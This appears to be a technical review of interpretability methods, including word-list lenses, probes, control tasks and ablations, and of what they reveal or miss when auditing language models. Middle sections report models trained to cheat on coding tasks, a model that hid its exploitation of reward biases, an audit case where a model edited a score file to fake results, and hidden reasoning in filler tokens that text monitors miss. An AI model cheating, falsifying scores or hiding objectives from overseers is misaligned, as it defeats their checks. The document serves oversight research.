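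A further check compared the score with the natural language autoencoder, the free-text method that had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts. The score's AUC was 0.853 on those 198 positions and a sample of the others. Because flagged positions are so rare, a threshold that catches half of them would also flag about 6,500 others, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Some of those 6,500 might be real cases that the autoencoder missed. Still, a score like this is better suited to choosing transcripts for closer reading than to deciding what a model believed.

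### Words linked to deception

The team also examined a model that colleagues had trained to misbehave. Its training began with synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning then taught it to cheat, and it became misaligned in other ways too. Later safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on agentic coding tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the versions saved after each of these three stages with a baseline that had gone through none of them. They gave all four versions 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten at the start of the response. The baseline's lists contained almost none of these words, while the other three versions' lists contained many, even for a simple request to write a function that checks credit-card numbers.

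Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents these words as a sign of the model's malicious goal. The comparison allows a weaker interpretation, because the words were already common after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. A model that has learned from many descriptions of cheating might associate code with "fake" and "trick" without planning to cheat. But reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, so the documents don't explain everything. Ablating the words and measuring whether the model cheated less would have been a good test, but the paper reports no ablation for this model.

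It reports none for a second deliberately misaligned model either. This model had learned that the systems used to score its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and it exploited them while hiding this from users. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens on all three kinds of prompt, including unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a baseline model. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions, so an auditor using only that method would have seen neither of these signs of the hidden objective.

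An experiment on honesty connects the listed words to behaviour. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. In a second test, with instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating 63 words raised the trained model's score only to 0.23, and it also raised the original model's, to 0.48. The listed words therefore account for most of the improvement in the first test, but a good part of the improvement in the second seems to depend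 on something else.

Several examples from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 are more anecdotal. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. Because the misconduct is visible in these transcripts, they are evidence that the lens lists relevant words when a model misbehaves openly, but they provide little evidence of how often the lens would do so when the output looks innocent.

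### Concepts that the lists left out

The clearest miss is line length. Claude used it to place line breaks when continuing a passage, but it did not appear in the lens then, although it did when the model had to state it. When asked for the first letter of the number instead, the model answered "F", for a length in the forties, and number tokens appeared at even more positions than when it had to state the number. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "S". So the lens can read line lengths from this model, and the number was missing during the continuation because the model handled that task differently. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic. They suggest that a concept enters the word list when the model has to report it or use it in an unfamiliar way.

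Their experiments with probes show a similar gap. For each of four properties, including verb tense and programming language, they built a probe from the difference between average states on texts with and without the property. They then removed the part of the probe that the J-lens reads. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the list. The opposite error occurred when they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python. The instruction raised "python" in the list, but the probe for Python code barely moved, so the word did not reflect how the model had classified the code.

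Swaps of listed concepts also failed often. The team wrote 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, then swapped one concept's direction for another's, such as "France" for "China". The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words.

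In most failures, the token direction was weakly active. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why this happens with numbers. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the part of its state that the lens reads, or it may represent these numbers within that part but along directions that don't match the number tokens.

The results are more encouraging for questions with one hidden step. For 90 such questions, the researchers computed a vector for the hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a combination of up to 25 token directions and a remainder. The token part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the token part fixed. The model therefore seems to rely mainly on the small part of the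 representation inside the word list for this kind of reasoning, which is the best reason to take a clean list seriously.

The readout also shows only a few concepts at a time. When the model read 80 unrelated words, the top 25 at any given comma included only about six of the words read so far, even counting each word's best rank over many layers. At a single layer, the top 25 included one or two. When a list of animals gave way to a list of colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words. The model can still retrieve earlier words through attention, so a concept missing at one position may be available from another.

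The researchers could make no sense of some lists. They don't know whether these lists came from noise, from concepts without single-token names or from content they failed to recognise, and they didn't measure how often such lists occur. An auditor should not count an unreadable list as clean, since it is no evidence that a concept is absent.

Automated auditors can make these mistakes on a larger scale. Gurnee and colleagues gave an investigating agent 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the agent scored about as well with the J-lens as with the natural language autoencoder, even though the reference answers came from that autoencoder. It did much worse with the J-lens on a transcript in which the model saw a reward function that favored even numbers, then answered 42 when a user asked for a random odd number. The lens listed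 "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

In the case of the unexpected Russian reply, the agent concluded from the early word lists that the model had no Russian-specific representations before the word "vodka". That may be true, but the agent couldn't know it from those lists.

For reasons like these, the researchers do not call the J-lens sufficient for monitoring. They argue that if training reinforces a harmful behaviour often enough, the model might carry it out as automatically as it breaks lines, without any related word appearing in the list. The lens might also miss a plan whose main idea has no single-token name. They recommend the lens as a low-compute addition to other methods, and Anthropic likewise calls it an imperfect tool.

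### Hidden steps in filler tokens

The audits of Claude can't show how often a word list finds a hidden concept, because nobody knows everything the models represented. Brauer and colleagues chose problems with known intermediate steps, so they could count how often a word list found them. Meaningless filler between the question and the answer, such as dots, helped their two models, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with it.

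| Task | Hidden step | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | The fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54 to 72 | – |
| Add two facts | Two atomic numbers and their sum | 21 to 24 | 27 to 36 |
| Find a letter in a name | The name, such as a city | 61 to 70 | 69 to 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | The middle variable | 31 to 61 | 18 to 36 |

The text between question and answer contains no reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text would find nothing. The logit lens still recovered most of the hidden values when a second language model judged its top 50 tokens.

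The lists also helped explain errors. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the lists showed the first fact at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, the lists still showed both facts but not the sum, so the model had apparently recalled the facts but failed to add them.

To test whether the model used what it stored at the dots, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. In one question of each pair, they replaced the vectors that attention reads from the dots with those from the partner question. With 100 dots, the partner's answer rose from 96th place to 11th, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. On the equations, the partner's answer rose from 236th to 15th, but the model gave it in only 6% of cases. When the task was to add two facts, replacing the vectors only at positions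 where the lens could read one of the facts had most of the effect, and replacing those at the other positions had almost none.

The hidden values all had names, and the researchers limit their conclusion to "cleanly decomposable tasks". The judge makes the method more flexible because it can put together a name that takes several tokens. In principle, it could also infer a concept that has no token from related words, as a reader might infer insider trading from "shares", "secret" and "tip". The four tasks don't test this, and it could work only if enough related words reach the top 50, which doesn't happen in the invented example of a spread-out concept.

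The method also subtracts the average scores over all examples. This removes formatting that the examples share, but it would also remove any concept that is equally strong in every example. A standing objective, like the one behind "reward" and "bias" on unrelated prompts, could therefore disappear from the list.

### Outside assessments

Brauer and colleagues also tried a J-lens on DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The J-lens found both facts and their sum at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, and the accuracy of the two methods differed by no more than two percentage points. The J-lens therefore works on a large model from another developer, but on this task it had almost no advantage over the older, simpler logit lens.

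The outside reviewer considered the evidence for hidden intermediate steps strong but expected false alarms as well as misses, partly because averaging over ordinary text gives imprecise directions. The reviewer expected this imprecision to cause more problems for interventions than for reading. Removing a direction that only partly matches a concept leaves part of the concept in place, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model wasn't using the concept.

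If the J-lens works only on larger models, the failed replication on GPT-2 is weak evidence about Claude. The original paper's results suggest that size may matter. Swapping the hidden step changed the answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. GPT-2 probably solves few problems that require a hidden step, so the lens would have few hidden steps to detect. The failed replication does show that the J-lens doesn't improve on the logit lens in every transformer, so auditors of small models can't rely on the success rates from Claude.

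### What a clean list supports

How much a clean list should reassure an auditor depends on how often the lens finds the concept when the model is using it. Let $s$ be that share and $p$ the probability, before looking, that the model is using the concept. If the lens never gives false alarms, the probability after a clean list is

$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

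Suppose $p$ is 10%. If $s$ is 85%, the highest rate for the top two tokens in the filler study, a clean list lowers the probability to 1.6%. If $s$ is 35%, the lowest rate, a clean list lowers the probability only to 6.7%. For line length during the continuation task, $s$ was essentially zero, so a clean list would leave the probability at 10%.

Nobody has measured $s$ for deception in a production model. The two deliberately misaligned models come closest, but the researchers knew how both had been trained when they chose which words to count. Hidden steps often appear in the lens when a model has to work out a plan in several steps from ideas with common names, so a list with no suspicious words is some evidence against such a plan, but very little against a practised habit or a concept that no token names.

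When none of the words an auditor is looking for appear in a readout, the auditor can report that those words did not reach a stated rank, with a particular lens, at the layers and positions examined. If the same lens has found those words in a comparable model known to represent the concept, the auditor can add that the concept is less likely to be present in a form the lens can detect. The readout alone does not justify concluding that the model did not recognise it was being tested or did not intend to deceive.

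## How to test whether a readout has missed a concept

If an auditor finds no trace of a concept in the word lists, they can apply stronger decoders to the same hidden states, then intervene to test whether the model uses the information those decoders detect. Each step needs its own control, because a flexible enough decoder will detect some difference between almost any two sets of texts. Sarcasm is a useful example because a remark can be sarcastic without containing any word that marks it as sarcastic.

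### Matched texts

The test starts with two sets of texts that differ in the concept but not in the words that usually signal it. Sarcastic and sincere comments from a website would be a poor choice, because the sarcastic ones probably contain more phrases such as "yeah, right", and a probe could tell the two sets apart by detecting those.

Swapping two names gives a better pair. In the sarcastic version, Ana loves long meetings and Ben hates them, and after four hours Ben says, "Just what I needed." In the sincere version, Ben loves long meetings and Ana hates them, and the rest is unchanged. The two versions have identical word counts, and a readout at the end of the remark is applied to the same token in both.

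Even when the words are matched, a probe might detect the speaker's dislike of meetings instead of the sarcasm, because the sarcastic speaker always dislikes meetings. A third set of texts, in which the speaker dislikes meetings and sincerely says so, can separate the two. If Ben hates meetings and says "That was far too long", a sarcasm probe should give the text a low score.

Gong and colleagues used a similar design for their sarcastic phrase, and Ma and colleagues' inserted words and paraphrases served the same purpose for reasoning features.

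Another check is whether the model recognises the concept at all, which can be tested by asking it after each text whether Ben meant what he said. If the model does no better than chance, there may have been nothing for the readout to miss. The question comes after the remark, so it can't change the states that the readout is applied to.

### A readout fixed in advance

Before looking at results, the researcher should write down the lens, the layers, the positions, the length of the list and the words that will count as a hit. For sarcasm, a hit might be "sarcasm", "irony", "joking" or one of their variants appearing in the top ten.

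A search over many layers and positions can easily find a hit by chance. Suppose that one of the chosen words reaches the top ten by chance in 1% of lists. A search of 30 layers at five positions covers 150 lists, and would find at least one hit in 78% of texts if the lists were independent. Lists from neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the number of hits still means little without the same count on the sincere texts.

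The readout also needs a positive control, a concept that it should find. If it misses the control, its failure to find another concept isn't evidence that the concept is absent. One option is a concept with a single-token name in similar text. Another is to ask the model, before the text, to decide whether the speaker is sarcastic. If "sarcasm" then appears in the word list, the lens can show it. In the experiments on Claude, grammatical terms and line lengths entered the list when the model had to report them. The split-word test served the same purpose for phrase vectors.

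### Stronger decoders, one step at a time

If the readout passes its positive control but shows no difference between the sets, the next step is to give a decoder more of the model's state.

| Decoder | What success here, after weaker decoders fail, suggests |
|---|---|
| Top tokens | A token names the concept |
| All token scores | The concept is spread over many token directions or is too weak to reach the list |
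| Best single unit | One unit carries the concept, but no listed token names it |
| Weighted sum of all units | The concept is spread over units |
| Several positions | The evidence is spread over the text, or the model stores it at another position |
| Nonlinear probe | The concept is not linearly readable at the layers tested |

A researcher should run the tests in both the token rows and the unit rows, even if the token scores already reveal the concept, because the two sets of tests concern different kinds of spread. The full list of token scores retains nearly everything in the state, so finding the concept with all of them doesn't show how many units carry it.

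The unit with the highest AUC may have scored well by chance. With 200 texts in each set, the AUC of an unrelated unit varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the best of 10,000 unrelated units would reach about 0.61. The researcher should therefore choose the unit, the layer and the pooling rule on some texts and measure the AUC on others.

A nonlinear probe comes last because it is the most likely to compute the concept on its own instead of reading it from the model's activations. It helps to try linear probes at every layer first, since a later layer may represent the concept linearly.

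### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much. Their main example was part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about language could help a probe predict these tags, so it had to learn them word by word. They defined

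$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and tested probes on ELMo, an older language model. All figures are percentages or differences between them.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

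All three probes seemed equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as well. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer helped restrain the probe, but dropout, the most common method, did not do so reliably.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word's identity easier to read.

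Low selectivity may also arise because hidden states encode which word they belong to, and a probe needs little more than that to learn a random tag for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a random task measures only the probe. It reports a prompt-based probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although other experiments in the paper suggested that this probe did little learning of its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids comparing real tags with random ones by measuring how briefly the labels can be described to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that memorises scores badly on this measure even if it is accurate, because its complexity or its need for many examples makes the description longer.

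A control task for whole texts needs something that recurs across them. In the sarcasm test, each kind of event (a meeting, a train journey, a family dinner) could get a random label, and a probe that learned these labels well could be recognising events. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in the same way. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help when patched into another run, and states from early in the reasoning help more often. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, to test whether a probe can succeed by recognising positions. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this shuffled control, by an average AUC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

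Shuffling labels across all texts is simpler than using a control task, but it tests something different. If no text appears in both the training and test data, nothing a probe learns from shuffled labels should apply to the test data, so it should score about 0.5. A higher score means the procedure has a fault, such as copies of a text in both sets. A score near 0.5 doesn't show that the real probe detects the concept, because a probe that only counts words would also fail on shuffled labels. In Nadaf's study, a control for common answers showed that six apparent successes on the colour task were false.

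### Word-only baselines

A word-only baseline is a classifier that uses the text but not the model's states. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives more weight to rare ones. The baseline should use the same training and test texts as the probe.

These baselines are often surprisingly strong. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained one to recognise sycophantic responses, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and it reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports baseline scores of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and for attempts to bypass a model's safety training, but lower scores for sentiment, which depends on negation and sarcasm. McKenzie and colleagues, however, found that their best word-counting classifier did significantly worse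 than the attention probe at recognising high-stakes conversations from new sources.

Even a probe with nearly perfect accuracy may depend on how its training texts were written. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on texts from the same datasets as their training texts, and a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The probes did far worse on other datasets. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29% on a new set of harmful requests.

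They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests. After another rewrite changed the phrasing too, the probes they tested flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

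Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. That is reasonable for those probes, but it doesn't show that the models' states lack a representation of harm. The training data contained few, if any, harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, so training did little to teach the probes the difference. Training on matched texts might have produced a better probe from the same states.

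Holding out vocabulary is a stricter test. A probe fitted to remarks about meetings and trains might be tested on remarks about food and weather that contain none of the same giveaway phrases. This also removes the advantage of memorising words. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a probe can only guess the tag of a word absent from training.

When a word-only baseline matches the probe, the probe may be counting words, or it may be detecting the concept in texts where the words alone are enough to identify it. Distinguishing these explanations requires texts with and without the concept that are more closely matched in wording.

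### Removing the encoding

A probe that passes these controls shows that the concept is decodable. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change the encoding and measure a behaviour that should depend on the concept.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT, an older model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for that property, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had the model predict words from the altered states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of the words correctly. The table gives percentages, except in the directions column.

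| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

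Probes easily decoded phrase boundaries, but the model apparently doesn't use them, since removing them did no harm. The model does appear to use coarse part of speech, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. For grammatical relations, the fall from 94% to 7% is much less informative than it looks, because removing 738 random directions, nearly all of the state, did almost as much damage.

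Removing a concept can also remove other information that shares its directions. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retraining its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably destroyed other information too.

The conclusion about phrase boundaries depends on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict, as it did in these tests. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to infer a missing word.

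Many studies remove only the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why finding no effect after this removal is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Suppose a state contains the concept $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe and the model can still read the second copy.

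Jiang trained small networks on tasks with known hidden variables, such as whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed the direction a probe had found, a refitted probe came within two percentage points of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. On the odd-or-even task and one other, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. Removing up to 100 directions by repeated probing eliminated 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%. A researcher who stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the networks didn't use the variable.

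The exception was one training run in which the network still solved the task after removal, even though a new linear probe performed at chance. The network may have kept the variable in a nonlinear form or computed the answer another way. A successful removal therefore rules out only linear encodings at the place where the researcher intervened.

Refitting a probe at one layer won't reveal copies of the concept that may exist elsewhere in the model. Even if the researcher has removed all sign of sarcasm from Ben's remark, the model might still recover his opinion of meetings when it processes the question. Later layers can also compensate for the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when an attention layer in the middle of a network was disabled, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost token scores. Before concluding that a model doesn't use a concept, the researcher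 should repeat the removal at later layers and other positions, and check that new probes fail there too.

### Random changes of equal size

An intervention can change behaviour just by disrupting the model, so its effect should be compared with that of a random change of the same size. A randomly chosen direction isn't always a fair comparison, because in a state with 4,096 dimensions it typically accounts for about 1/64 of the state's length, and removing it changes almost nothing. Jiang therefore also used random directions along which the states varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction.

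*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same principle to a vision model. Its random changes keep the size and position of the real intervention but lose its relation to what the model computed. One version flips signs, so each coordinate also keeps its magnitude.

The value that replaces the concept also matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats an ablation as a dose that varies from text to text. Setting a component to zero or to its average can push some states outside the range the model normally produces. The model's behaviour might then reflect the unfamiliar state more than the loss of the concept.

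### Swaps that create their own effect

Replacing sarcasm with sincerity is an alternative to removing it. If $h_b$ is the state for one text, $h_s$ is the state for its partner and $d$ is a direction of length one, a swap along $d$ gives

$$h' = h_b + d\,d^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

A swap is more natural than adding a vector at whatever strength produces the desired answer, because the partner's own state determines the strength of the change. But even a swap can have an effect that doesn't normally occur in the model.

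Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose that a state has two coordinates. The first differs between sarcastic and sincere texts, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer, but it is always zero. Let the two states be $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$. Copying the whole second state into the first run does nothing, because later layers read zero either way. A swap along the diagonal, $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives

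$$h' = (0,0) + (1,1) = (1,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1 and the answer changes, although that coordinate would be 0 for either text on its own. Makelov and colleagues call this second direction dormant. They found a real example in a feed-forward block, where a learned direction seemed to control which of two names a model chose, even though the block as a whole contributed very little to the choice.

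Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often swapping along a learned direction changes a model's answer more than swapping the whole state. They used a common method that trains the direction so that the swap produces the intended answer. Across six small models, swapping along the learned direction moved the answer significantly further than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and text region. For example, in a film review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, they replaced the state at the verb "cherished" with the state from a negative review. Swapping the whole state produced 9% of the change that came from replacing the entire review, and swapping only along the learned direction produced 86%.

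Most of the excess came from the training goal. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, the result was close to that effect. So was the result from the difference between two groups' average states on most tasks, which involves no training on the answer. They therefore recommend reporting the whole-state swap beside every learned one, and not treating the excess as stronger evidence that the model uses the concept there. They also combine each region with one other before concluding that the whole state has no effect, because a model may need both.

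Researchers disagree about how to interpret the excess. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues argue that such effects can reveal real but latent causal structure. The disagreement matters for a missed concept because an auditor wants to know what the model did with the text, not what an intervention could make it do.

### An invented example

Suppose that a researcher applies this procedure to 200 sarcastic and 200 sincere texts. All the numbers here are invented. The lens passes its positive control. A related word then appears in the list for 24 of the sarcastic texts (12%) and 20 of the sincere ones (10%). Treating the texts as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

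$$0.02 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}}$$

or about −4 to 8 percentage points. The interval includes zero but also includes a modest real difference, so the researcher can't claim that the list contains no information about sarcasm. It is a poor detector either way. A readout that gives only a hit or a miss has an AUC of one half plus half the difference, which is 0.51 here and would be 0.54 at the top of the interval.

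A linear probe on the state at the end of the remark reaches an AUC of 0.90 (95% interval roughly 0.87 to 0.93) on texts it wasn't trained on. The word-only baseline reaches 0.55 and the shuffled-label control 0.52, and neither is clearly different from chance.

Before any causal test, the researcher can conclude that the states contain linearly readable information that separates these sarcastic texts from the sincere ones, and that the fixed word list largely missed it. Word counts are unlikely to explain the separation. If the probe also gives low scores to sincere complaints, the information is probably about sarcasm and not just dislike. The researcher can't yet say that the model uses this information.

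For the causal test, the researcher asks whether Ben meant what he said. The model normally gets 88% of the sarcastic texts right. The researcher removes the concept by repeated probing at the remark and in the later layers, until a new probe scores only 0.53. There are several possible outcomes:

- **Accuracy falls to 55%, but only to 86% after a random change of equal size.** The model probably uses the encoding to answer this question. The case is stronger if it still recognises sincere remarks and still knows who likes meetings, because then the removal hasn't just confused it.
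- **Accuracy stays at 87%.** The model doesn't seem to need this linear encoding for this question. It could still use it for another task or work out the sarcasm again from the context.
- **Accuracy stays at 87%, but a new probe still scores 0.89.** The removal failed, probably because the state contains redundant copies, and the result says nothing about use.
- **Accuracy falls to 55% after both the real and the random change.** The intervention damaged the model in general, and the researcher needs a smaller one.

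Swapping the value along the learned direction with that of the sincere partner would provide a further check, if the researcher also copies the whole state. If the swap along the learned direction changes the answer but copying the whole state does not, the intervention may have created the effect.

### What each pattern of results means

The table assumes matched texts and, except in its last row, a readout that passed its positive control.

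| Word list | Probe and its controls | Removal or swap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear difference | Probe well above all controls | Behaviour changes much more than after a random change of equal size | Missed concept, which the model uses in this task |
| No clear difference | Probe well above all controls | Not yet tested | Missed concept, use unknown |
| No clear difference | Probe well above all controls | No change in behaviour, and new probes fail | Decodable but apparently unused in this task |
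| No clear difference | Probe well above all controls | No change in behaviour, but new probes succeed | Missed concept, use unknown because copies remain |
| No clear difference | Word-only baseline about as good as the probe | Any result | Possible word counting; repeat with better matched texts |
| No clear difference | Probe no better than its controls | No change in behaviour | No evidence either way; the concept may be absent or encoded in a form these tests can't detect |
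| Fails its positive control | Any result | Any result | No evidence from the word list; repair or replace the readout |
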